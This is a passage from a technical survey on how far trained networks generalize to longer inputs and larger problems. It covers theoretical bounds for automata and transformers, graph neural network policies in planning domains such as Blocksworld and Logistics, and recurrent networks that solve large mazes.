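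We can write a tower as a string with one symbol for each block above x, and label it "yes" if the policy clears x. Clear-x labels every string "yes", so it needs one state. Stop-at-four labels strings of up to four symbols "yes" and longer ones "no", so it needs six states, five to count from zero to four and one for anything longer. With c = 6, the bound is ten, so towers with up to ten blocks above x are enough to identify the rule among all rules with at most six states. A training set that ends at four blocks guarantees this only among rules with at most three states, since 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. Relying on the bound with that training set would require assuming in advance that the right rule has at most three states.

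The theorem also assumes that every label is correct and that the training set includes every short string. With two symbols and 20 states, strings of up to 38 symbols are enough, but there are about 550 billion of them.

### Rules with no computable bound

Chen, Ma and Li prove that a computable bound on example length exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same rule. Given such a bound, an algorithm can decide this by comparing the two rules on every string up to that length. Conversely, only finitely many descriptions have complexity at most c, so an algorithm that can tell which pairs differ can find the first string on which each differing pair disagrees. The length of the longest of these strings is the bound.

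No algorithm can decide whether two context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as matching brackets, generate the same strings. These grammars can still be learned in the limit, but there is therefore no computable bound on how long the examples must be.

For transformers, the network design behind current language models, the theory goes through a small programming language called C-RASP. Its programs count how often something has occurred so far in a string and compare the counts. The simplest class in Chen, Ma and Li's paper answers yes when

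a · (number of ones) > b · (length) + d,

where a, b and d are whole numbers no larger than T in absolute value. Strings of length on the order of T² are enough to identify such a rule. "More than half the symbols are ones" and "more than 50/99 of the symbols are ones" both belong to this class. They agree on every string of up to 98 symbols and first differ at length 99, on strings with exactly 50 ones.

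Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) show in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that there is no computable bound on how long training examples must be to identify programs with two layers of counting. Their proof turns any polynomial equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its symbols solve the equation. To verify 3 × 2 = 6, for example, the program checks for three x's followed by two blocks, each with three z's and one y, plus marker symbols that let it compare the blocks by counting. If the equation has no solution in whole numbers, the program rejects every string.

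With a computable bound, someone could find out whether the equation has a solution by testing the program on all strings up to that length. No algorithm can do this for every equation, as the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem showed. The necessary training length must therefore grow faster than any computable function of the program's size. The same holds for transformers with two or more layers if they round their numbers everywhere except inside attention, the step that combines information from different positions.

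Chen, Ma and Li give a bound for some two-layer programs, but those programs can't use constant offsets, such as the four in "at most four more a's than b's". Without offsets, a program can't check that brackets match up to a fixed depth.

If the transformer also rounds inside attention, it can count only up to a threshold, so there is again a bound on how long training examples must be to settle which rule it learned. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that this bound is exponential in the size of the network and that no smaller bound works in general. For example, a one-layer transformer with precision p can be built to accept only strings with at least 2^p a's. If p is 20, training examples shorter than 1,048,576 symbols can't distinguish it from a network that rejects every string.

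| Class of rules | Measure of complexity | Training length that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | c states | 2c − 2 |
| One-layer counting rules | largest constant T | order of T² |
| Two-layer counting rules without offsets | largest constant T, K counters in the first layer | T to a power proportional to K |
| Transformers that round everywhere | size of the network | exponential |
| Two-layer C-RASP in general | size of the program | no computable bound |
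| Context-free grammars | length of the description | no computable bound |

These are worst cases, so a particular two-layer rule may be easy to identify from short strings. For every rule in the table, some finite length is enough to identify it, but without a bound, nobody can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program alone.

### Replacing a long input with a short one

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, take a different approach, which also shows why short examples can carry information about long ones. Let f be the trained network and g the network that computes the intended rule, and suppose they nearly agree on every input up to length N. For any long input x, the proof constructs a short input z, of length at most N, on which both networks behave almost as they do on x. Then

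|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(z)| + |f(z) − g(z)| + |g(z) − g(x)|.

The first and last terms are small because each network gives nearly the same output on z as on x. The middle term is small because z is short enough that training covered it. So f and g nearly agree on x as well.

Constructing z is the difficult part. In a one-layer network with limited precision, attention on a long input averages over the symbols tied for the highest score, because every lower score rounds to zero. The output then depends roughly on the proportions of different symbols among those tied. A string of 600,000 zeros and 400,000 ones can therefore be replaced by a string of six zeros and four ones. In general, z can't match every proportion exactly, and it has to match them for f and g at once, so a smaller permitted error ε requires a larger N.

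The bound for one layer is, up to a constant factor, the larger of two quantities:

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷s⁶τ²/ε².

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between attention scores, L measures the size of the networks' weights, and s is the number of different symbols. The network's information about position must repeat with period Δ, except that the last τ or so symbols are treated specially. With p = 16 and γ = 1, the first quantity is 65,536. Halving the gap raises it to about 4.3 billion. Halving the permitted error multiplies the second quantity by four, and doubling the period multiplies it by 128. Izzo and colleagues note that attention may start to behave in the required way at much shorter lengths than the first quantity indicates.

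With two layers, matching the proportions of symbols is no longer enough, because the network can also respond to which symbols are next to each other. The proof therefore builds a shorter string z by keeping random stretches of x. Such samples preserve the relevant statistics on average, so at least one suitable z must exist. The theorem assumes unlimited precision, and its bound grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

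These two results require f and g to nearly agree on every short input. A third theorem requires only a small average error but assumes that long and short inputs come from similar random sources. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because if short inputs use one set of symbols and long inputs another, no amount of training on short inputs helps, and the switch could happen at any length. The tower example has the same problem when every small instance has one tower and the larger ones have three.

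### A few long examples against many short ones

The theorems so far give the length that training examples must reach, but most assume that the learner sees every short string. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, drop this assumption for transformers that round every number to a fixed finite set. They first show that if two such transformers give identical outputs at every position of every string up to a certain length C, they give identical outputs on all strings.

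The proof uses an automaton that reads a string and tracks everything that could affect whether the two networks' outputs differ. Because the networks can count only up to a limit and never erase what they have stored, this automaton can never return to a state it has left. In the shortest string on which the networks disagree, every symbol must move the automaton to a new state, since deleting a symbol that left the state unchanged would give a shorter string on which they still disagree. The string is therefore no longer than the longest possible chain of state changes.

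One of their two formulas for the length is a binomial coefficient:

C = (rL + s choose s),

where L is the number of layers in the deeper network and s is again the number of symbols. The number r depends on the arithmetic. It is five if the network can add four copies of a positive number but five always overflow. With two layers and two symbols, this gives C = (12 choose 2) = 66. Four layers raise it to 231, and two layers with four symbols give 1,001. The other formula grows only in proportion to the number of layers, but exponentially with the width of each attention head, and the smaller of the two values applies. At the precision of ordinary training, both are far too large to use as practical limits.

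Even in the smallest of these examples, there are about 1.5 × 10²⁰ strings of up to 66 symbols, so a learner can see only a sample. Suppose it sees N strings, chosen at random from all strings up to length K, and returns a network that fits every label. With high probability, its error rate on longer random strings is at most

s/(s − 1) · B / (N · a(K)).

B grows with the size of the networks and with the confidence required. The term a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with a 1/s chance of success. It appears because each random symbol has at least a 1/s chance of moving the automaton to a new state, as long as one can still be reached. After C such moves, further symbols in the string cannot show any new behaviour.

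For two symbols and C = 10, the table shows how many strings the formula requires for a fixed error, as multiples of the number that would be enough if every string were fully informative.

| Maximum length K | a(K) | Relative number of strings | Strings × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 12 | 0.019 | 52 | 622 |
| 15 | 0.151 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 0.588 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 30 | 0.979 | 1.02 | 31 |

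Doubling the length from 10 to 20 cuts the number of strings needed for the guarantee by a factor of about 600, and the total amount of text by a factor of about 300. Beyond length 20, extra length hardly helps, and additional text is better used for more strings than for longer ones. Below length 10, the formula gives no guarantee for any number of strings.

In one of the paper's tasks, the network must say whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared in a string. The answer is no for every string with fewer than 15 symbols, so a network that always answers no fits such data perfectly. If each letter is equally likely, about three in a million random strings of length 15 contain all the letters, compared with about 60% at length 50. Henry and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on this and two other families of tasks, and tested them on strings five times as long as those in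 training. Again, far fewer training strings were needed when the strings were longer. The researchers compared only networks that had reached perfect training accuracy.

A long training example can have a short description, such as "a repeated a million times, then b". In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that, among rules that count only up to a threshold, any two different rules disagree on some string with a short description. This reduces the number of examples that suffice for an ideal learner from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the rule.

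That number can still be too large in practice. One of their example rules accepts strings with an even number of a's, up to a maximum of k. C-RASP can express this rule for every k, but trained transformers fail to extend it to longer strings even at k = 50. The upper bound on the examples needed grows exponentially with k, and Zetzsche and colleagues think this explains the failure. For the simpler rule "more than k a's", the bound grows only polynomially.

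### From strings to planning problems

A planning policy can also be expressed as a rule that labels strings. Each string describes the objects, the current state, the goal and a possible action, and its label is "yes" if the policy takes that action. The identification problem is the same for these rules, and their complexity can again be limited in advance.

The numerical bounds carry over less easily because they depend on the encoding. If every block has its own symbol, a larger instance contains symbols that never occurred in training, and none of the theorems for a fixed alphabet applies. Even if the number of names is capped, C grows quickly with the number of symbols. In the example with two layers and r = 5, it rises from 66 with two symbols to 184,756 with ten. Spelling the names out in digits keeps the alphabet small, but someone would then have to prove that a network of the right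 kind can still express the policy.

Most strings aren't valid planning instances, so a set of solved problems can't satisfy a theorem that assumes agreement on every short string. Random strings are also a poor model of planning instances. A policy can have a low average error on them and still fail on a very tall tower, which a random sample would almost never include.

The size needed also depends on what the labels record. If they record each action, a three-tower instance is enough to distinguish clear-x from dismantle-all, the policy that takes every tower apart. But no instance can distinguish them when the labels record only whether x ends up clear, because both policies clear x.

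All these results concern outputs. Two networks that give the same answers on every problem may compute them differently, and *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) describes such a case in looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. On some tasks, later steps erase distinctions between earlier states, so a network can give correct answers on longer problems without reproducing the true intermediate states.

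### Whether training finds the simplest rule

The theorems are also about idealized learners, not real training. The Minimum-Complexity Interpolator tries rules in order of complexity until one fits, which is far too slow for general use. Henry and colleagues study a learner that returns any network that fits the data, and another that samples networks at random until one fits. Real training adjusts a network's parameters step by step, and these proofs don't show that it will end at the simplest rule.

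There is evidence that training doesn't reliably settle on one rule. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024), transformers learned to add numbers up to 2.5 times as long as those in training, but only with the right data format and way of encoding positions. Even then, success varied widely with the network's random starting values and the order of the training data.

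Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, offer a partial explanation. They calculate what share of a one-layer transformer's possible parameter settings solves a task exactly on all inputs of length n. The share doesn't shrink as n grows when the task is to report the first symbol of a string. It falls roughly in proportion to 1/(n log n) when the task is to decide whether most symbols are ones. It falls as 1/n³ when the task is to look up the symbol at a given position, so making the input ten times as long cuts the share to a thousandth.

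Accuracy at ten times the training length followed the same order, at 100%, 83% and 60%, where guessing would give about 50%. When Zhu and Chiang changed the network so that the share of exact solutions for the lookup task fell only as 1/n, accuracy on that task rose to 85%. But the share doesn't always predict accuracy. Adding wave-like position signals to the majority network made its share shrink much faster, yet its accuracy was 88%, slightly better than before.

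## Which rules can graph neural networks carry to larger problems?

The bounds for strings carried over poorly to planning, partly because a larger instance contains objects with new names. A graph neural network (GNN) computes its output from the relations between objects, not their names, so the same trained weights give an answer for five blocks or five hundred. That answer can still be wrong. A GNN can't express some rules, and others need information from further away than its layers can carry it. Training can also fail to find a rule that the network could have expressed.

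### How the network reads a planning state

A planning state is a set of true facts, called atoms, such as on(c, b) and clear(c). Goals enter as extra atoms with predicates of their own, so on_G(b1, b2) means that b1 must end up on b2. The network that Ståhlberg and colleagues used in their 2022 study of optimal values keeps a vector of numbers f(o) for each object o. It updates all the vectors in rounds, one for each layer. In round i, an atom q = p(o₁, …, oₘ) produces one message for each of its objects:

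(m(q, o₁), …, m(q, oₘ)) = combₚ(fᵢ(o₁), …, fᵢ(oₘ))

Each object then merges its messages with its own vector:

fᵢ₊₁(o) = comb_U(fᵢ(o), agg{m(q, o) for every atom q that mentions o})

Both combₚ and comb_U are small neural networks. The function agg turns any number of messages into one vector, for example by taking the largest number in each position. After L rounds, the network passes each object's vector through another small network, adds up the results and converts the total into a value V(s). The planner moves to the successor state with the lowest value.

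All the weights are in these small networks. There is one combₚ for each predicate, and Blocksworld has the same predicates however many blocks there are, so extra blocks add vectors and messages but no weights.

Take a tower with x at the bottom and a, b and c stacked above it in that order. In the first round, the atom clear(c) marks c as having nothing on it. In the second, on(c, b) passes that information to b, whose vector can now record one block above it. After the third round, the vector for a can record two blocks above it, and after the fourth, the vector for x can record three.

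The choice of agg can affect how well a network handles larger instances, because an object in a large instance may receive many more messages than any object did in training. A sum grows with the number of messages, while a maximum stays within a similar range. In the 2022 study, networks that took a maximum solved all 306 test instances from eleven tasks, while networks that summed solved 270. Ståhlberg and colleagues note that their theory doesn't explain the difference.

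### Rules that need three variables

Logic gives a precise description of what these networks can compute. First-order logic builds statements from predicates with words such as "and", "not" and "there exists". C2 is the part of it that uses only two variables but can also count, as in "at least three blocks". A formula may use its two variables repeatedly, so C2 can describe long chains. For example, "something on x has something on it" becomes

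∃y (on(y, x) ∧ ∃x on(x, y)),

where the second x stands for a new object.

Ståhlberg and colleagues rely on a theorem that Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020. The theorem covers yes-or-no properties of a vertex that first-order logic can define. A basic GNN can compute such a property if and only if a certain fragment of C2 can express it. In this fragment, an edge must link each new variable to the previous one. The fragment is equivalent to a standard description logic. D2L, the system that learned rules from five-block instances, built its features from this kind of language, so the two approaches have much the same limits on what they can express.

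Rovers, a domain about vehicles that collect samples on a planet, needs more than C2. Each rover r has its own map, which the atoms can_traverse(r, x, y) describe. Rover r can get from x to the sample in k steps if

Pₖ(r, x) = ∃y (can_traverse(r, x, y) ∧ Pₖ₋₁(r, y)).

This formula needs r, x and y at the same time. A message can use the vectors for all three, but the network has nowhere to store the result because it keeps separate vectors for r and x and none for the pair.

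The experimental results match the theory. In the 2022 study, the Rovers training instances had 15 to 52 objects, and the test instances had 67 to 116. The networks solved all 26 test instances, but only 20 with a shortest plan. In the other ten tasks, every plan was a shortest one. One of these tasks was clearing a block, with 2 to 9 blocks in training and 12 to 17 in the test.

A control experiment in Vacuum, where several robots share the job of cleaning one spot, isolated the cause. With a separate map for each robot, the network found a shortest plan in one of 20 instances. The count rose to four when the number of robots was limited to five, and to all 20 when all the robots shared one map. With a shared map, the argument r is redundant and two variables are enough.

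Coverage, the share of instances solved, can hide this kind of failure. In *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024) tested Vacuum again with up to 93 locations. The ordinary network solved all 20 instances, but its plans averaged 215 steps, while a more expressive network needed about ten. They say the ordinary network reached its goals "incidentally". The planner could not return to a state it had already visited, so even aimless movement eventually led to the dirty spot.

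### Distances longer than the network is deep

Even a rule that fits into C2 may need more rounds than the network has. Many planning rules depend on distances, which C2 can define step by step. Let T(x) mean that x is a target and E(x, y) that one step leads from x to y. Then

P₀(x) = T(x),
Pₖ(x) = ∃y (E(x, y) ∧ Pₖ₋₁(y)),
SPₖ(x) = Pₖ(x) ∧ ¬Pₖ₋₁(x).

Pₖ(x) is true when a path of k steps leads from x to a target, and SPₖ(x) is true when the shortest such path has k steps. For towers, the targets T are the clear blocks and each step goes from a block to the one on top of it, so SPₖ(x) is true when exactly k blocks lie above x. Each increase of one in k requires another round of messages.

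The 2022 study writes the optimal value for clearing x, in states where x isn't yet clear, as

V* = H + Σ (2k − 1) · [SPₖ(x)], for k from 1 to N.

The bracket equals one if the statement inside it is true and zero otherwise, and H is one if the gripper holds a block. The factor is 2k − 1 because the goal here doesn't require an empty gripper. N is the height of the tallest tower the formula covers.

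Suppose N is four, which is enough for towers in training with up to four blocks above x, and the planner is then given a tower with five.

| State | Blocks above x | Formula with N = 4 | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Top block in the gripper | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| That block on the table | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| That block back on the tower | 5 | 0 | 9 |

None of the brackets is true for five blocks, so the formula gives the start a value of zero, the same as a finished task. The only legal first move is to lift the top block. The planner then puts the block back, because that state has the lowest value, and repeats this forever. An observer would probably call this a capability failure, although the planner is following a formula that was exact on every training tower. If the planner may not revisit states, it has to put the block on the table, and from there the formula is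 correct again.

The example only illustrates what can happen, since a real network might not output zero for a tall tower. But a ban on revisiting states did help in the second study from 2022, in which Ståhlberg and colleagues used the optimal values only to set loose limits on the learned values. The networks had 30 layers, and the table shows the results for the version of training that allowed plans longer than the shortest possible.

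| Domain | Objects in training | Objects in test | Solved | Solved without revisiting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 4–7 | 9–17 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Delivery | 12–20 | 29–85 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gripper (moving balls between rooms) | 8–12 | 16–46 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Miconic | 3–18 | 21–90 | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Visitall (visiting cells of a grid) | 4–16 | 25–121 | 11 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
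| Spanner, with walking back allowed | 6–33 | 22–320 | 24 of 41 | 30 of 41 |
| Reward | 9–100 | 225–625 | 3 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Logistics | 5–18 | 15–37 | 0 of 28 | 17 of 28 |

Ståhlberg and colleagues trace the failures in Reward and Spanner to distances longer than 30 steps. In Reward, the test grids were up to 25 cells wide and had obstacles, so the nearest item could be more than 30 steps away. A network with L layers can detect that a path of up to 2L steps exists between two objects, because information from each can meet halfway, but it can't measure a shortest path longer than L steps.

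The Blocksworld tests stayed well within this range, with at most 17 blocks for 30 layers. The paper predicts from the network's design that the network may be unable to clear a block when the number of blocks above it is much larger than L. The tests didn't include such towers.

The depth limit can also favour a wrong goal. Suppose every training state has one tower, with x at the bottom, and some loose blocks. A network can detect in one round whether a block rests on another block, and its final sum can count all the blocks that do. In these states, that count equals the number of blocks above x, so twice the count plus H equals 2n + H, the value function for clearing x and emptying the gripper. With several towers, a planner that follows the count will take them all apart, because every removal lowers the value. This is the dismantle-all policy from the tower example. The count needs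 one layer however tall the towers are, while the intended function needs another layer for each extra block. More varied training states prevent this mistake. The second 2022 study collected states by exploring outwards from each starting position, so its Blocksworld data included states with several towers, where the two functions differ.

### Supplying the missing relations

Designers can add a relation to the input if the network can't work it out. Ståhlberg and colleagues did this with *derived atoms*, which follow from the other atoms in a state. In Logistics, separate atoms record which truck a package is in, which location the truck is at and which city the location is in. Linking the package to the city takes three variables. After the researchers added four derived predicates of this kind and retrained the network, it solved all 28 instances without revisiting states, up from 17.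 This is good evidence that the missing relations had caused the failures.

But the plans were still more than five times as long as the shortest ones, and the planner solved only four instances when revisits were allowed. In the 2023 policy-gradient study, Ståhlberg and colleagues added a derived atom for packages already in the right city and trained the policy to reach the goal without entering a cycle, rather than to minimize the number of steps. The policy then solved all its Logistics tests, with plans about 11% longer than the shortest. The original failure therefore came from both a relation the network couldn't express and the conflict between optimal and general policies.

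Derived atoms can also remove the need for a deep network. In the version of Spanner where the agent can walk back, the researchers added an atom linking each location to every later one. The distance to the exit then equals the number of linked locations, which the network can count in one round. On a smaller test set, a network with ten layers and no derived atoms solved 12 of 36 instances. With derived atoms, five layers solved 31 and two layers solved all 36. However, the added atoms make the input larger, since 100 locations produce about 10,000 of them.

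The two-layer network did better than the five-layer one. Since two layers were enough to express a rule that worked, the five-layer network didn't lack depth. The authors suggest that it overfitted, meaning that it relied on accidental features of the training instances. If so, this is a case of rule misgeneralization, but we can't tell from coverage alone which rule the network had learned.

In their 2024 study, Ståhlberg and colleagues looked for a more general remedy. In theory, a network that keeps a vector for every triple of objects can use three variables, but 50 objects make 125,000 triples, so they used pairs, of which there are 2,500. Their network receives extra atoms that connect the pairs (o, o′) and (o′, o″) to the pair (o, o″), so it can combine two relations into a third. A setting t controls how many of these atoms it gets. With t = 1, o and o′ must appear together in some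 atom of the state, and so must o′ and o″.

In Logistics, this network trained on instances with two to five cities and solved all 20 tests with 15 to 19 cities, while the ordinary network solved 10. Coverage rose from 9 to 14 of 20 in Rovers and from 9 to 15 in Grid, a domain with keys and locked doors. But the extra messages slow training, and the authors think this is why coverage in Gripper fell from 18 of 18 to 11.

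The Edge Transformer can also use three variables but solved none of the Logistics tests, so expressive power alone was not enough. The paper attributes the failure to how the network merges messages. Its attention weights depend on the number of objects, so a larger instance produces numbers of a different magnitude from those in training.

One test from this study comes close to identifying a wrong rule. In Navig-xy, a robot crosses a grid with blocked cells, and the objects are the rows and columns rather than the cells. To find a path around a wall, the network must pass information from the cell (x, y) to its neighbour (x, y′), but no atom mentions x, y and y′ together. The authors conclude that the ordinary network can only compute Manhattan distances, which count the rows and columns to the goal and ignore walls. A planner that follows these distances turns back when the only path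 leads away from the goal, and then cycles.

The ordinary network solved 60% of the test grids, and the network with t = 1 solved all of them. The training grids had fewer than 30 cells and the test grids had at most 32, so the layout of the walls probably mattered more than size. The evidence for this particular wrong rule is what the network can express and how it did on two example grids. It solved the grid where Manhattan distances are a good guide and failed on the other.

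### When training misses a rule the network can express

In the cases so far, the network usually lacked some information. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) shows that a GNN can fail on larger graphs even when the right rule is very simple. The task is to count a graph's edges, which a one-layer network can do at any size. The paper proves that if the training graphs aren't diverse enough, training from random starting weights will, with probability one, reach a solution that doesn't generalize.

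A simplified version shows why. Suppose a network has to count the edges in a graph by computing w₁ + w₂d for each vertex with d neighbours and adding up the results. Every edge has two ends, so the right weights are w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1/2. But if every vertex in the training graphs has three neighbours, any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1.5 fit the training data perfectly. For example, w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0 fit, although this rule ignores edges and just multiplies the number of vertices by 1.5. Gradient descent moves the weights from their random starting point to the nearest solution, which has zero probability of being exactly the right one.

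Regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights, doesn't solve the problem. A penalty on the squares of the weights leads to w₁ = 0.15 and w₂ = 0.45. For vertices with 30 neighbours, these weights give 13.65 edges per vertex instead of 15, an error of 9%. The paper shows that penalties on absolute values don't reach the right solution in general either.

In this example, size alone doesn't make the rules fail. All the fitted rules give the right count for a graph with a million vertices if each has three neighbours. They fail when the local pattern changes, and the paper studies small and large graphs whose local structures differ strongly. The same distinction applies to planning domains. In the competition instances used in *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, Blocksworld problems have up to 20 blocks in the training set and 488 in the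 test set, but the largest instances in both sets have about two atoms per block. In Rovers, the number of atoms per object rises from about nine in the largest training instances to nearly 500 in the largest test instances. GNN policies do much better in Blocksworld than in Rovers, as this difference would suggest. But Rovers also needs three variables, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

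The original Spanner domain gives a clearer case of a failure in training. In this domain, the agent can't go back for a spanner it has missed. In the policy-gradient study, the training instances had at most six spanners and four nuts, and the test instances had up to 24 spanners and 12 nuts. Policies trained with the two methods solved 18 and 15 of the 22 test instances when they always took their most probable move. The instances they failed on had more spanners or nuts than those in training.

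Ståhlberg and colleagues found no logical reason for this failure, since C2 is enough to recognize a dead end. When they replaced the network's estimates of state values during training with exact values from a table, the resulting policy solved every test instance. They conclude that the original training probably sampled too few dead ends. Their result rules out a limit on what the network can express, but the original policy may still have learned a wrong rule. For example, a policy that collects about as many spanners as it needed in training and then walks on would fail in the same instances. Recording how many spanners the agent had picked up when it failed would help show whether it had learned such a rule.

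*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* reports the opposite result in Spanner. Training was unstable, but the final policy solved all 90 test instances, with up to 833 objects. The authors think this is because a simple rule, "pick up every spanner", works at every size even though it wastes steps. An optimal policy has to stop collecting spanners once it has enough, so training towards optimality discourages the simple rule. This is a hypothesis, but a tester could look for the rule in the plans.

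### Tests with hundreds of objects

The early studies tested networks on instances with tens of objects, or at most a few hundred. Work from 2026 uses the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, which has ten domains with 90 test instances each. The largest Blocksworld instance has 488 blocks.

*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* trains a GNN in a loop with a search algorithm. At first, the network's estimates don't help choose actions, and the search solves only the easier instances. The states and plans it finds become training data, and the improved network then guides further searches. The method most often selects instances that it solves with more search than necessary. This lets it progress to harder and larger problems without example plans from another planner.

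After training on Blocksworld instances with up to 29 blocks, the network solved all 90 test instances without search, including one with 488 blocks. This is consistent with the depth limit, which concerns distances, because hundreds of blocks can stand in many short towers. The network also solved every Miconic instance, but only 73% of instances in Transport (a package-delivery domain), 24% in Rovers and 14% in Sokoban.

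Using the same network to guide a search often made these results worse. With the search limited to 10,000 steps, coverage fell from 100% to 79% in Blocksworld and from 100% to 27% in Spanner. One reason is that large instances offer a huge number of actions. The other is that a search must also compare states in different parts of the search, and the network was worse at this than at ranking the actions in one state, which is all a policy needs.

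The results of Ståhlberg and colleagues' 2022 study of optimal values fit this explanation. They tested how well a linear formula could recover distances from the network's internal activity. In Visitall, the error rose from 0.06 on the training data to 1.91 on larger grids, yet every plan was still as short as possible. They infer that the network still ordered the distances well. The same analysis suggested that the Blocksworld network had learned a different quantity from the one they expected. For the goal of putting x on y, their formula counts the blocks above x and the blocks above y separately, but the network seemed to represent only the sum, which is enough to compute the right value.

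*Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* reduces what the network has to express. Before each decision, a short search explores the states ahead and keeps only those that make some atom true for the first time in the search. The network takes the whole search tree as input, encoded as one graph, and the policy can then jump to any state in the tree, even one many actions away. In Delivery, n packages take 2n jumps on a grid of any size, so the network no longer has to measure long distances. A coarser test of novelty keeps the search manageable with hundreds of objects.

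This method solved 668 of the 900 test instances. LAMA, a traditional planner that searches for each solution, solved 586, and a similar GNN policy without lookahead solved 519. The competition divides each domain into 30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard instances. The researchers tested the five best versions of each trained policy and reported the best result, which may slightly overstate how well the learned policies perform.

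| Domain | Without lookahead (easy / medium / hard) | With lookahead (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 30 / 30 / 16 | 30 / 30 / 30 |
| Satellite | 30 / 21 / 0 | 30 / 30 / 28 |
| Rovers | 27 / 0 / 0 | 30 / 24 / 13 |
| Ferry | 29 / 29 / 4 | 30 / 30 / 20 |
| Sokoban | 14 / 0 / 0 | 13 / 0 / 0 |
| Floortile | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Satellite, a domain about pointing satellites and taking images, and Rovers both need more than C2. Their improvement supports the authors' view that the search handles distinctions the network can't express. In Floortile, where robots paint tiles and can trap themselves, the policies failed even on the easy instances, so there was no working policy to test at larger sizes. The authors attribute this failure to a weak training signal.

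Some of the failures without lookahead may be due to the experimenters' limit of 1,000 choices per run rather than to the policy. Without lookahead, each choice is a single action, and the benchmark's example plans for the largest instances have 1,786 steps in Blocksworld and 3,895 in Ferry. Shorter plans may exist, but a policy that follows the right rule at every step could still reach the limit before the goal. Such a run counts as a failure in the coverage figures, just like one where the agent wandered aimlessly or followed a wrong rule.

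### A proof for shortest paths

For one important part of planning, finding shortest paths, there is a proof that training can produce a rule that works at any size. It concerns the Bellman–Ford algorithm, in which each vertex v keeps an estimate d(v) of its distance from a starting point. The estimate is zero at the start and infinite everywhere else. In each round, every vertex updates its estimate to

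d(v) = min(d(v), min over neighbours u of d(u) + length(u, v)).

After k rounds, the estimates are correct for every vertex whose shortest path has at most k edges. The update has the same form as a round of message passing, with a minimum in place of agg.

*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) studies GNNs whose structure matches the Bellman–Ford algorithm. Training includes a sparsity penalty, which favours networks with few active weights. The paper proves that if such a network minimizes the penalized error on a particular small set of graphs, it implements Bellman–Ford exactly and so gives correct results on graphs of any size or structure. If training only comes close to the minimum, the error on other graphs is at most proportional to how far the penalized error is above the minimum. In the paper's experiments, ordinary gradient-based training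 found these solutions.

The edge-counting example turned out differently because many rules fit the training graphs and the penalty favored a wrong one. Here, the authors chose the graphs, the form of the network and the penalty so that only the right rule minimizes the training error. The result also goes beyond coverage by establishing which algorithm the network carries out.

Even with the theorem, a network needs more depth for longer paths, because Bellman–Ford needs one round for each edge on a path, though the rule in each round stays the same. Small errors can also matter when a planner uses the distances to choose its moves. The distances of neighbouring cells on a grid often differ by a single step, so their order is guaranteed to be preserved only if each error stays below half a step.

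## Do networks that solve larger mazes follow the intended rule?

Some recurrent networks pass their data through one block of layers repeatedly, which gives them the extra depth that longer paths need. Such a network can run the block 30 times on a small problem and 3,000 times on a large one with the same trained weights.

Networks of this kind, trained only on 9×9 mazes, have solved mazes with more than a hundred times the area. Their designers took this as evidence that the networks had learned an algorithm. Later tests suggest that the best-studied network learned something close to an algorithm, but one that finds the shortest path only in mazes without loops.

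### Running one block for longer

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* The network receives a picture of a maze with the start and goal marked in colour, and must return a picture of only the shortest path between them. One wrong pixel counts as a failure. Maze sizes include the walls, so a 9×9 maze has 5×5 cells and a 99×99 maze has 50×50.

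Networks that had trained on 9×9 mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 test mazes. When the researchers gave them five more iterations, they solved over 70%. But running the block for much longer made the answers worse, a problem that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call *overthinking*. They made two changes to prevent it. The first, called recall, gives the block a fresh copy of the maze at every iteration:

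φ₀ = p(x), φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁, x), answer = h(φₘ)

Here x is the maze, p turns it into an initial internal state φ₀, r is the reused block, and h reads the answer from the state after m iterations. In the earlier design, r received only the previous state, so errors could gradually corrupt the network's record of the maze.

The second change was to train the block to finish the maze from a half-solved state, which the network reaches by running for a random number of iterations. This discourages steps that work only at a particular iteration.

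With both changes, the networks solved 97% of 59×59 mazes. Without the second change they solved 83%, and without recall they failed at this size. After 2,000 iterations, the networks solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel. When the researchers moved the goal after a network had solved a maze, or replaced the network's internal state with one from another maze, it still solved the maze it was receiving as input. Bansal and colleagues concluded that the network had synthesized a scalable algorithm.

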